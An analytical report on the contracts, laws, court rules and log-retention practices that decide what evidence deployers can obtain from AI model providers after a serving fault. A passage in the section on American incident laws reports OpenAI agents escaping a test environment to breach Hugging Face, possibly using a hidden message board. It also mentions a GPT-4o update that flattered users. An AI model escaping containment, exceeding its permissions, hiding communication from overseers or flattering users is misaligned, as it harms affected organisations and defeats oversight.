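Neither right covers a fall in quality. An auditor sent to Anthropic by the insurer could check who had access to policyholders' data, but could not demand to see how the servers routed requests in August. Anthropic also allows the results to be used only for regulatory audits and for confirming compliance with the addendum, so the insurer could not freely use them in a dispute about badly sorted claims.

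AWS promises 12 months' notice before it ends a material function of a service, which looks like the strongest promise on retirement. It probably doesn't protect a customer who depends on one particular Claude model, because the service is Bedrock rather than the model. ConductAtlas quotes a passage in which AWS classes other companies' models on Bedrock as "Third-Party Content". AWS can also terminate immediately if its relationship with a technology partner ends. Anthropic can end the whole contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

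Anthropic and OpenAI both delete a customer's content within 30 days after the contract ends, with some exceptions. Anthropic may keep what it needs to resolve a dispute, and it will return a copy of the content if the customer asks within those 30 days. A deployer should therefore ask for its data and put the dispute in writing before it cancels.

### Limits on testing

The most obvious test after a fault is to re-run old requests, which Anthropic's terms allow. They forbid customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate" its services or to use them to build competing products, but sending the same 500 claims again and comparing the answers is ordinary use. Anthropic also makes customers responsible for evaluating whether the outputs are suitable.

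Tests that try to identify which model a provider is actually running are riskier. OpenAI's terms ban reverse engineering, which they define to include any attempt to discover the "underlying components" of its services and systems. This may cover sending carefully chosen prompts to check whether a deployer is getting the model it paid for. The terms also ban bypassing safety measures, which some security tests do on purpose. A customer that breaks these rules loses the contract's protection against claims for indirect losses, so it should get written permission before running such tests.

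AWS permits benchmarks only if whoever runs one gives AWS all the information necessary to replicate it. If the insurer tested with real claims, it would have to hand over policyholders' accounts of their burglaries and car crashes, so it would do better to use invented claims.

Cohere, a Canadian model provider, has the strictest wording. Its terms, which appear in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, forbid using its products "for the purpose of benchmarking" but make the customer solely responsible for evaluating the accuracy of outputs. The ban appears among rules against building rival products, which suggests that Cohere had competitors in mind. Read literally, though, it would stop an insurer from running a fixed test each morning to see whether the model had changed.

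### Customers who buy through a host

The insurer buys Claude through AWS, and the two companies give conflicting accounts of whose terms apply. Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?* tells customers of other platforms that the platform's terms govern their use. According to AWS, Anthropic sells its own models on Bedrock, and anyone who uses them agrees to Anthropic's terms. That version of the terms, dated August 2025, is almost identical to the one for direct customers. I would follow the AWS page, since it contains the contract itself. But the customer agreement with AWS also applies to third-party content, so the insurer has two contracts for one service.

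Two contracts apply when a deployer uses Claude on AWS's Bedrock platform. In its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic disclaims responsibility for the platforms on which others host its models, and AWS gives no warranty for third-party content. If Claude answers badly on Bedrock, each company can therefore refer the insurer to the other, and each may be right to do so.

The 48-hour notice is also of limited use because it covers only breaches of Anthropic's own security. If someone steals prompts from AWS's machines, the insurer has to rely on its data addendum with AWS. The exception is what Anthropic calls "Covered Models". Anthropic may keep and review inputs and outputs from these models even when the customer uses a host, and even if Anthropic had agreed to keep nothing. It handles that data under its own addendum, so its notice duty should then apply. The insurer should find out whether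 its model is a Covered Model, since that also determines whether a second company may have copies of the affected requests.

In practice the insurer has to write to AWS and Anthropic separately. It should ask AWS which of the insurer's requests ran on affected machines and whether the repair has reached the insurer's region. It should ask Anthropic about the cause, the dates and what a bad answer looks like. The terms don't oblige either company to answer such questions about a serving fault. AWS does, however, require customers to help it trace a problem that their own content may have caused.

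The seller on Bedrock depends on the model. Alibaba trained the Qwen models, which come under licences published on Hugging Face, but AWS sells them, so a Qwen customer can turn only to AWS. Cohere sells its own models on Bedrock but receives no customer data there except usage figures and whatever a customer sends to its support staff.

Buying through a software vendor adds another contract. Hyland, whose products can run on Bedrock, has a one-page *Additional AI Terms* (2026) that simply refers customers to AWS's service terms and to the terms for each model. A hospital that bought such a product would have to read three companies' contracts to learn what it could ask for.

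### Clauses that would supply evidence

Lawyers have already drafted some of the missing terms. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses*, from October 2024, provides sample clauses for contracts under English law. Its contributors came from law firms and from companies such as JP Morgan Chase and Bupa. It uses "provider" and "deployer" as the EU defines them.

Under the sample clauses, either side must tell the other "as soon as possible" when it finds that the AI system caused, or probably caused, a serious incident. Both must then cooperate in investigating, reporting and correcting it, and the provider must give the customer copies of any report it makes to the authorities under the EU's AI Act. A serious incident means death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the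 environment. A claim sent to the wrong queue would usually be none of these. The most valuable part of the draft for our purpose is therefore the blank it leaves for incidents specific to the customer's use, where the parties can add errors of this kind.

The insurer could fill it in and add what else it needs, roughly as follows:

1. **Incident.** Any fault, change or act of the provider's own AI agents that has degraded the customer's responses, or has reached the systems that serve the customer, including where the provider has good reason to suspect this.
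2. **First notice.** Within 48 hours of confirming an incident, by email to a named address, with the models, hosts and dates affected and a statement of what is still uncertain.
3. **Postmortem.** Within 30 days of the repair, with the cause, the share of requests affected on each host and the reason the provider's tests missed it.
4. **Affected requests.** A list of the identifiers of the customer's own affected requests or, if the provider can't produce one, the dates and conditions under which errors occurred.
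5. **Preservation.** From the first notice, the provider keeps its existing routing records, settings and request logs for 12 months, even if the contract ends.
6. **Repeat tests.** The provider runs an agreed set of invented claims on the repaired system and, where it can still reproduce the fault, on the faulty one, and hands over all the answers.
7. **Regulators.** The provider answers questions from the customer's regulator directly and lets the customer see the replies.

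The deadlines in the second and third clauses are realistic. Anthropic already accepts a 48-hour deadline for personal data, and it published its account of the Claude Code faults three days after the last repair. OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face breach 44 days after the intrusion ended, so a contract might allow 60 days when an attack is under investigation. The fourth clause is less certain. Anthropic could calculate what share of requests went to the wrong servers in 2025, so it must have had some record of them, but it is not public whether that record could be traced to individual customers.

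The Society for Computers & Law offers draft clauses that partly cover other requests. A company that builds its own system on a general-purpose model can demand, within five days of asking, the technical information that EU law entitles it to. If the customer cannot readily access logs, a drafting note suggests a specific duty to provide them. The draft is weak on changes, because the provider must report a change in the system's legal classification, but notice of any other change is only something the parties "may wish to consider". The incident clauses do not mention a list of affected requests, the preservation of records or repeat tests, so the insurer's lawyers would have to argue for those without a precedent from this draft.

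### What providers can object, and who can bargain

A provider has reasonable grounds to resist some of these demands. Details of how it routes traffic could help competitors and attackers. Its logs contain other customers' data, which Anthropic, for example, has promised to keep confidential. A separate investigation for each customer would cost far more than the revenue from one paying $11,000 a year. A frank postmortem may also later be used as evidence against the provider.

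Most of these objections have an answer in the companies' own documents. The provider can limit the list of affected requests to the customer's own identifiers, which reveals nothing about anyone else. It can show more sensitive records to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement, as Anthropic's addendum already allows for security. It can write one postmortem for all customers and charge for further work. If the provider fears that disclosure will be treated as a confession, Anthropic already includes a sentence stating that a breach notice is not an admission of fault, and the parties could copy it into a clause on quality. I find the cost objection the most convincing, particularly against repeat tests that would require the provider to rebuild the faulty system.

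Agreeing to confidentiality can limit how a deployer uses an explanation, however. OpenAI treats audit results as its own confidential information. An insurer that accepts a private explanation on similar terms can show it to its lawyers, and to a regulator where the law requires, but might not be allowed to quote it in a letter to the policyholder whose claim went wrong. It should negotiate at least one paragraph that it can pass on.

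Whether a provider will negotiate depends largely on the customer. A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (2025), a briefing from an international law firm, describes companies that build on somebody else's model as the "squeezed middle". Their own customers demand firm promises about privacy and copyright, but the companies may be unable to get matching promises, or enough information, from the model provider. The Society for Computers & Law says integrators are unlikely to promise their customers more than the original provider promised them.

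According to A&O Shearman's briefing, the parties to contracts for AI services negotiate heavily over help with legal compliance, and developers often accept detailed duties to supply what deployers need for their own regulators. This suggests that an insurer has a better chance of getting affected request identifiers if it asks because its supervisor will want them than if it asks out of general concern. The insurer may also have more success with its host, AWS, than with the model provider, since it already pays AWS to store its data and is probably a more important customer there.

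A concession has to be in a document that the contract recognizes. OpenAI gives a signed order form priority over its standard agreement but treats terms in a customer's own purchase order as void. Anthropic can change its standard terms by posting new text, which takes effect after 30 days, while a customer's amendment needs both parties' signatures. The AWS customer agreement excludes additional terms connected with a request for proposal or a questionnaire. Many institutions send suppliers long questionnaires before they buy and file the answers as assurance. Under a contract like AWS's, a reassuring answer about incident reports does not by itself bind the supplier.

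## What laws and courts can make a provider hand over

An institution that lacks the bargaining power to improve its contract may still have legal rights. The European Union and several American states have passed laws requiring AI companies to document their models and report certain incidents. But most of that information goes to regulators, who seldom have to share it with the institutions that depend on the models.

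The broadest of these laws is the EU's AI Act of 2024, parts of which the European Commission's AI Office enforces. Under the Act, a "provider" is either a company that offers a model or one that builds a finished AI system, even if the model inside is somebody else's. An insurer that wrote its own claims sorter is therefore that sorter's provider, though "builder" is a clearer name. The Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that filters job applications.

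| Rule | Who must give | What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Basic documents about the model | Builders | Since August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 53 | The same | Fuller documents, with test results | AI Office, on request | Since August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Suppliers to a high-risk system, including model providers | Information, access and help, as a written agreement specifies | The system's builder | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
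| AI Act, Article 73 | Builder of a high-risk system | Report of a serious incident | National authority or AI Office | Within 2 to 15 days, probably from the same dates |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Report of a critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 |
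| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The same | State agency | From January 2027 |
| EU, DORA | Computing suppliers of financial firms, through their contracts | Help with incidents; audits and access for critical functions | The financial firm and its supervisors | Since January 2025 |
| US court discovery | Parties to a lawsuit, and outsiders under subpoena | Relevant documents and data | The party that asks | During the case |

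### Documents about the model

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks, to keep two sets of documents. The fuller set describes the model's training and testing and includes "the results of its evaluation". The AI Office can request it, and national authorities can ask the AI Office to request information for them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers who build on the model get a shorter set, from which the provider may withhold trade secrets. Providers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

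The European Union's *Annex XII* (2024) lists the minimum contents of the shorter set. These include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the release date, how the model interacts with other hardware and software, the format of inputs and outputs, and the origin of the training data. This information helps a deployer integrate the model but doesn't record its failures. An insurer could receive everything on the list and still not know that a routing error had sent its requests to the wrong servers in August.

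Many providers follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to these duties. Its transparency chapter, published in July 2025, includes a standard form for documenting a model (European Commission, 2025). Signatories promise to answer a builder's request for further information, normally within 14 days, if the builder needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to comply with the Act. They keep old versions of the documents for ten years. After a failure, a builder could use them to find out what the provider had said about the model's limits at the time.

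Researchers and staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo argue in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that builders still get too little information. They drew up 488 questions that the builder of a hiring system should be able to answer to show that it complies with the Act. One is whether the builder has identified events in other companies' systems that could cause errors in its own. With a closed model, the builder can monitor outputs and track versions, but it depends on the provider for much of the explanation. The shorter set of documents contains only material from the fuller set and omits the detailed account of how the provider trained the model and why it made its main design choices. The Code's form largely keeps this division.

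The argument is convincing for a builder that must show before launch that its system is sound. For an institution investigating a failure, the fuller documents would help less than the paper might suggest. The evaluation results would give it a baseline for comparison, but information about training methods and design choices doesn't show what the provider's servers did on a particular day.

### A duty to agree on access and help

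Article 25(4) could provide more of what an investigation needs. It requires the builder of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other assistance the builder will receive to comply with the Act. The insurer's claims sorter would not qualify, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but not the sorting of claims for burst pipes. If the insurer used the same model to rank job applicants, that system would be high-risk.

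In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The regulation added "AI model" to the things a supplier might provide under Article 25(4), which makes clear that model providers are covered. It also made breaches punishable by the Act's second-highest tier of fines, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's list of eight changes to prioritise, omits the change to Article 25(4), although it may be among the most valuable for a builder.

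The Omnibus also strengthened Article 25(2), which applies when someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one. For example, an employer might start using a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The chatbot's original provider must then tell the employer about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it targeted access for testing. But the provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

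None of these rights can help with a failure this winter, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The delay spares builders some work but also denies some of them a right against their model providers. For example, a firm that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could not invoke Article 25(4) against its provider.

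*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far of how much a builder could demand once the rules apply. The paper, written for the think tank CERRE, appeared shortly before the Omnibus became law. On Schnurr's reading, a supplier must answer a request only if the builder needs the information to meet a specific obligation under the Act. A request for everything about the August fault would therefore fail. A builder would do better to ask for the dates on which accuracy fell, and to point out that the Act requires builders to monitor their systems' performance after launch.

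Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the builder concerning the high-risk system. Companies further up the chain would pass information down through their own contracts. This is practical, since a builder may not know all its indirect suppliers, but each company in the chain could delay the answer or make it less complete. An employer that bought a hiring tool from a software vendor would depend on the vendor to ask the host, and on the host to ask the model provider.

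More controversially, Schnurr thinks suppliers should be able to escape the duty by ruling out high-risk use in their terms, unless their conduct shows that they knew of such use and accepted it. Article 25(4) contains no such exception, and the Omnibus did not add one. CERRE's members include large technology companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the series, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents. The recruitment paper, which has co-authors from a bank, looks at the same law from the buyer's side and argues for more disclosure by suppliers. Both papers note that the AI Office can publish model contract terms to settle such questions, though it had not published any when the recruitment paper was written.

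### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 73 requires the builder of a high-risk system to notify the authorities when the system contributes to a death, serious damage to property or another "serious incident". The law firm Jones Walker summarises the deadline as two to 15 days, depending on the incident. The builder normally reports to the national authority where the incident occurred.

The builder must also investigate, but if a model provider's serving fault caused the harm, the evidence is on the provider's machines, and Article 73 does not oblige the provider to cooperate with the builder. Schnurr points out that any duty to help must come from Article 25(4), and therefore from the two companies' agreement. The Act also requires builders to keep the logs under their control, but these seldom include the provider's own. Schnurr suggests that the agreement should cover the provider's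 logs, urgent questions during an incident, and warnings when the same model has caused an incident in another customer's system. The warnings would be particularly valuable because the builder might otherwise have no reason to investigate.

Sources disagree about when the reporting duty begins. A website that reproduces the European Union's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates that apply to the other high-risk rules. The Omnibus does not name Article 73 among the provisions it postpones, but the bank is probably right. The article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply.

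Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, but they do not have to send their customers a copy.

The AI Office can obtain far more than any customer can. The Omnibus gave it sole charge of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. In those cases, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They can also order a company to explain its system and keep whatever data they need. If the company refuses, the AI Office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover.

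A customer can prompt an AI Office investigation by filing a complaint, but it has no right to the evidence the investigation collects. The AI Office may use that evidence only to enforce the Act, and only the company under investigation has a right to see the case file. The customer can read the final decision, which the AI Office must publish with the parties' names and the main findings. The AI Office would have examined the evidence behind those findings, so they would probably be reliable, but they might be published long after the insurer had to decide what to do about its claims. The AI Office's exclusive authority also doesn't cover the insurer's own system, because the insurer and the model provider are different companies.

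### American laws and the Hugging Face breach

California, New York and Illinois each require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents", and define the term identically. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report, while from 1 January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California also requires a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It exempts the reports from its public records law, so a deployer cannot obtain one by filing a request. The state will publish only anonymised summaries.

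The definition leaves out nearly every failure that a deployer is likely to experience. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, explains that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Anthropic's serving bugs and the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users fell far short of these thresholds.

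Arnold and Llerena doubt that the laws would cover even the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Only the fourth kind of incident might apply, and it has several conditions:

- **Deception.** The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents broke out of their test environment, but in July the public could not tell whether they had tried to hide it.
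- **No test designed to elicit it.** OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive the company, so this condition is arguably met.
- **Catastrophic risk.** The incident must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. This is the hardest condition to meet, since the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

OpenAI's later account of a hidden message board makes deception somewhat easier to argue, but it doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk, and all the conditions must hold at once. Of the three laws, only California's was in force in July.

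The commentary's best objection is that a developer has to establish the important facts before it knows whether it must report them. An investigation would reveal whether agents deceived their developer, but the purpose of a reporting law is to bring such investigations to a government's attention. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is harmed. They would also give agencies the power to investigate, because present laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary.

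They also want governments to pass warnings to vulnerable companies where appropriate. Without these warnings, stricter reporting would do little for a bank or a hospital. A California official might learn that a provider's agents had escaped while the provider's customers were still relying on its status page for information.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can ask questions even if no incident meets one of these definitions. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Its power over deceptive practices could be particularly useful against a provider that makes false statements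 about its model. But the FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential, so customers would probably have to wait for a public complaint or a settlement.

### What financial firms can insist on

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, is more useful than the AI Act to a European insurer investigating its claims sorter. Since January 2025, DORA has governed how the EU's banks, insurers and other financial firms manage their suppliers of computing services, whether or not those services involve high-risk AI.

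Article 30 of DORA lists what the contracts must contain. Every supplier must agree to help the financial firm when an incident affects its service, either at no extra charge or at a price fixed in advance. It must also cooperate with the firm's supervisors. If the service supports a "critical or important function", the contract needs several further terms:

- precise performance targets, so that the firm can tell when the service falls short
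- notice of any development that might materially affect the supplier's ability to meet them
- a right for the firm, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor to inspect the supplier and copy relevant documents on site

The supplier can propose another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. An insurer that sorts 3,000 claims a day with a model could reasonably classify the sorting as an important function, since a long failure would disrupt the service that policyholders pay for.

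These terms would let the insurer check much more evidence. It could send an engineer to examine how the provider had routed the insurer's requests, which Anthropic's standard audit clause does not allow. It could also ask for help identifying the affected claims without first proving that anyone had stolen personal data. A provider might argue that a small drop in accuracy isn't an "incident", so the insurer should define the word in its contract.

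DORA's broad definition of a computing service covers digital and data services supplied on an ongoing basis, which includes a model that a firm rents over an API. But the duty to have the right contract falls on the financial firm. A model provider that refuses the required terms does not break the law, though the firm should then not buy from it. The standard terms of Anthropic and OpenAI limit audits largely to data protection, so a European bank that accepted them without negotiating would probably have an inadequate contract for a critical function.

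An insurer that buys Claude through AWS needs evidence from both AWS and Anthropic, so the contract terms DORA requires must bind both companies. The insurer can contract with each company directly, or AWS can include the terms in its subcontract with Anthropic.

EU supervisors can also directly oversee technology companies on which the financial sector depends heavily. In November 2025 they named 19 such companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not the model providers Anthropic and OpenAI. Supervisors can question the largest hosts themselves, but for Anthropic and OpenAI they still depend mostly on financial firms' contracts.

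### Evidence through the courts

In American civil cases, each side can require the other to hand over documents and data before trial. This process, called discovery, covers material that is relevant to a claim or defence, as long as the burden of producing it is proportionate to the needs of the case. A party can also subpoena a company outside the lawsuit. Most European courts order much less disclosure.

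An insurer that wants to sue Anthropic or OpenAI faces the arbitration clause in its contract, and arbitrators usually allow less discovery than courts. More likely, the insurer will need evidence because a policyholder has sued it over a mishandled claim. The model provider is then not a party to the case, and Cen and colleagues note that non-parties have stronger protection than parties against demands for access.

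Courts have been reluctant to order companies to disclose their source code. According to the paper, parties disputed access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, in 24 proceedings, and the court declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. In *Chubbs*, a California case, the court accepted published descriptions of the method and existing validation studies as sufficient. Most model providers could expect to cite similar reasoning in their own defence, and could offer a postmortem and published test results in the same way.

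The best reply comes from *Pickett*, a New Jersey case in which the court did grant access. The court noted that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies supporting the program. The defence could also cite an earlier examination of FST, a program based on the same method. FST's code left out certain genetic data. This was not apparent from its documentation, and people later showed that it could overstate the likelihood of guilt. But the defence knew this only because another court had already ordered the release of FST's code. A deployer without such a precedent would find it harder to show that a provider's description might be incomplete.

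These were criminal cases, where American discovery rules are generally narrower than in civil ones, so the insurer may be less likely to be refused than the refusal rate suggests. But a person facing prison has a stronger claim to see the evidence than a company in a dispute over a burst pipe.

Data can be hard to use even when a court allows access to it. In the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI gave the news publishers two virtual machines for searching its training data. After the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching, their programs and search results disappeared from one of the machines, and each side blamed the other. The publishers then sent OpenAI, by its count, nearly 500 million requests to admit or deny particular facts. The two sides eventually compromised on a search for the publishers' web addresses and for matching six-word sequences.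 A deployer would benefit from agreeing on the search method before paying anyone to search.

The publishers had more success with logs. The court ordered OpenAI to retain ChatGPT's outputs, including those from chats that users had deleted, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had failed to keep the logs secret. This shows deployers that users' privacy does not always prevent disclosure. But few customers could afford such long litigation, and a court can't order a company to produce records that no longer exist. In *Mehrara*, a Canadian immigration case, officials had deleted the relevant spreadsheets daily. A company that isn't a party to a lawsuit generally has no duty to preserve records before it receives a subpoena, so as soon as the insurer learns of a fault, it should ask its provider to keep the relevant records.

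Our insurer should also be careful how it describes the model's role. State Farm, an American insurer facing a discrimination suit by two Black homeowners, admitted using almost two dozen automated or rules-based tools to route claims and help identify fraud, but argued that employees ultimately decided each claim. If our insurer told its policyholders the same thing, the provider could quote it to argue that the model's records are irrelevant.

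A written promise, by contrast, can make evidence about a model relevant. UnitedHealth also described its model as only a guide, but the families' claim for breach of contract went ahead because its policies had promised that physicians would make the decisions, so the model's actual influence mattered. Similarly, a provider's written promise to serve a fixed snapshot would make it much easier to argue that records of what it served are relevant.

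### A proposed test for judges

Judges now decide case by case what a provider must hand over. Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test based on existing legal principles such as relevance and proportionality.

The judge first compares the evidence each side has, and denies the request if the party making it could already prove its case or could not prove it even with everything the other side holds. The insurer would pass this test if the provider had a usable record of the affected requests to the model. It might fail over a fault like the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, which Anthropic itself could not reproduce.

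Next, the judge divides the benefit of the requested access by the risk to the company that would give it. Benefit means roughly what the other side would have to spend to get equivalent access itself. Risk includes the size and likelihood of a possible loss, such as a leaked trade secret. The judge then calculates the same ratio for a baseline, the minimum access needed to reproduce the basic elements of the legal claim. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high as the baseline's.

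Suppose the insurer wants a list of its affected requests. Without the list, adjusters would have to review all 42,000 claims at $5 each, so the list's benefit is $210,000. If the risk to the provider is $10,000, the ratio of benefit to risk is 21. The baseline might be a chance to run some claims through the faulty configuration, with a benefit of $100,000, a risk of $50,000 and a ratio of 2, so the list passes easily. The provider's complete routing software might be worth $250,000 to the insurer but expose the provider to a risk of $5 million, which gives a ratio of 0.05, far too low to pass.

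The invented numbers make this comparison look more exact than it would be in court, where each side would hire an expert to inflate or deflate them. Measuring benefit by the cost of a substitute is also a problem when there is no substitute, because the insurer could not recreate a server log that only the provider ever had, however much it spent. A judge could treat the log's benefit as enormous, but then almost any request for unique records would pass. Under this comparison, though, a provider would still have to explain why a particular disclosure is risky, which is better than a general appeal to trade secrecy.

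In the last step, the provider can offer an alternative that is equally useful and has at least as good a ratio. It might let an expert run supervised tests, or produce request identifiers instead of raw logs. It could also refuse access and let the court assume that the missing evidence would have been unfavourable. Refusing makes sense only when the provider is a party to the case. If a policyholder has sued the insurer, an unfavourable assumption about the model would not harm the provider but could cause the insurer to lose.

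## Logs and the reconstruction of an incident

A right to a provider's records is of little use once the provider has deleted them. Providers delete much of what they store about a request within about a month, and each company that handled the request has a different part of the record.

### Who holds which record

Suppose one of the insurer's claims concerns a burst pipe. The insurer's software sends a prompt to AWS and receives an answer, along with the model's name and a request identifier. The insurer can save all of this with the time and the claim number. AWS, as the host, can log which account called which model, and when. Whoever runs the model's servers can record which server took the request, its configuration and whether a safety filter intervened. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the deployer may not see this reasoning trace in full.

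The request identifier is easy to overlook. If the provider eventually supplies a list of affected requests, an insurer that threw away its identifiers can't match the list to its claims. It could try to match by time, but software that sends claims in batches may send dozens in the same second.

### How long the records last

OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs may contain prompts, answers and safety classifier results. Its Responses API also stores answers for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off, while its older Chat Completions API normally stores nothing beyond the abuse logs.

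Anthropic's documents are harder to reconcile. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. *API and data retention* says it does not retain conversations by default, except for Covered Models such as Claude Fable 5.2, for which *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days.

"Up to 30 days" and "within 30 days" are upper limits on retention. They protect privacy but don't guarantee that a record will still exist on day 20. An investigator needs a minimum retention period, which the providers promise only for some models and interfaces.

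| Record | Who holds it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers, times, model names, request identifiers | Deployer | As long as it chooses |
| Access logs | Host | Depends on the host and the customer's settings |
| Prompts and answers sent through the API | Provider or host | OpenAI: up to 30 days in abuse logs. Anthropic: at least 30 days for Covered Models, otherwise 30 days at most |
| Conversations that safety systems flag | Provider | Anthropic: up to 2 years, and up to 7 years for the classifiers' scores |
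| Transcripts of agents that the provider runs | Provider | Anthropic and OpenAI: until the customer deletes them |
| Routing records and server settings | Provider or host | Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's retention pages give a period |

The records in the last row are the most useful ones after a serving fault. A customer should ask in advance how long they are kept.

Some logs are less useful than their names suggest. OpenAI says its API audit logs cover administrative changes, such as new users and keys, but not prompts or answers. Its separate compliance logs for enterprise customers last 30 days, and OpenAI advises customers who want to keep them longer to download them continuously. A software firm may have better records from its coding tool than from the API, because Anthropic's Compliance API stores transcripts of Claude Code sessions run on employees' machines for six years by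 default.

On Bedrock, it isn't clear who holds the text. For Claude Fable 5, AWS requires customers to turn on a setting called "provider_data_share", which suggests that Anthropic receives a copy, but according to Anthropic's more recent documentation, the retained data is kept inside the host's environment. The insurer would have to ask both companies, preferably in its first week.

Thirty days is also shorter than the six weeks Anthropic took to explain its 2025 serving bugs. A customer that waited for the explanation before checking a 30-day log would have found the earliest records already deleted.

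### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and answers after responding. Hospitals and banks often want this because nobody can later steal the text from the provider. But if a customer reports a bad answer three weeks later, the provider has no text to examine.

The exceptions to zero retention rarely help with an ordinary fault. Anthropic may keep a conversation that its safety systems have flagged, and OpenAI keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse. A burst-pipe claim sent to the wrong queue would trigger neither. But zero retention applies to content, and a record of which server handled a request need not contain any. A customer with this arrangement should ask for routing records, which may still exist even though the text is gone.

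In 2026 the two companies differed on whether their most capable models could be available on these terms. Since 9 June, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for Covered Models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, for example when somebody sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic expected customers to dislike the decision, according to a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

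OpenAI responded in August with a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated software that looks for patterns of misuse in content that the customer stores or encrypts with its own keys. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, and the customer investigates from its own records. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic then announced a comparable scheme that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts.

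Both schemes could leave more evidence with the customer, but neither company designed its scheme for investigating faults. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as cyberattacks and stolen credentials. Its documentation calls the records kept in the customer's storage "Sealed Safety Data", so a bank should check whether its own staff can open them, and how far back they go, before treating them as its log.

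### The insurer's 400 bad responses

Suppose the insurer's 42,000 claims took 50,000 requests, because long claims need a second one. Suppose also that the provider raises its estimate of the affected share from 0.5 to 0.8 per cent in its postmortem. The expected number of bad responses is then 400 (50,000 × 0.008). If the fault affected each request independently, the true number would very probably be between 360 and 440.

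Faults often cluster, though, as Anthropic's "sticky" routing error did. Imagine that the provider's router keeps each batch of 500 requests on one server. The insurer has then sent 100 batches, each with a 0.8 per cent chance of reaching a faulty server. The expected number of bad responses is still 400, but the likely outcomes are very different:

- There is a 45 per cent chance (0.992 to the power of 100) that the insurer received no bad responses.
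- There is a 36 per cent chance that the fault hit one batch, which makes 500 bad responses.
- There is a 19 per cent chance that it hit two or more, which makes at least 1,000.

Exactly 400 is impossible in this case, and only the routing record would show which of these happened.

If the insurer saved its prompts and answers, it can still narrow the search by resending all 50,000 requests to the repaired model. If 3 per cent of sound answers change on any repeat through ordinary randomness, and 30 per cent of bad ones change, about 1,490 sound answers and 120 of the 400 bad ones would come out differently. Adjusters could review these roughly 1,610 answers at $5 each for about $8,000, compared with $210,000 to review every claim. The other 280 bad answers led to the same queue as the repaired model's answers, so they probably did no harm.

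This is a reasonable way to correct claims, but it does not reliably show what the fault did, because only about one in 13 of the changed answers would be due to the fault and the insurer could not tell which. An insurer that has to explain itself to a regulator or a particular policyholder would still want the provider's list.

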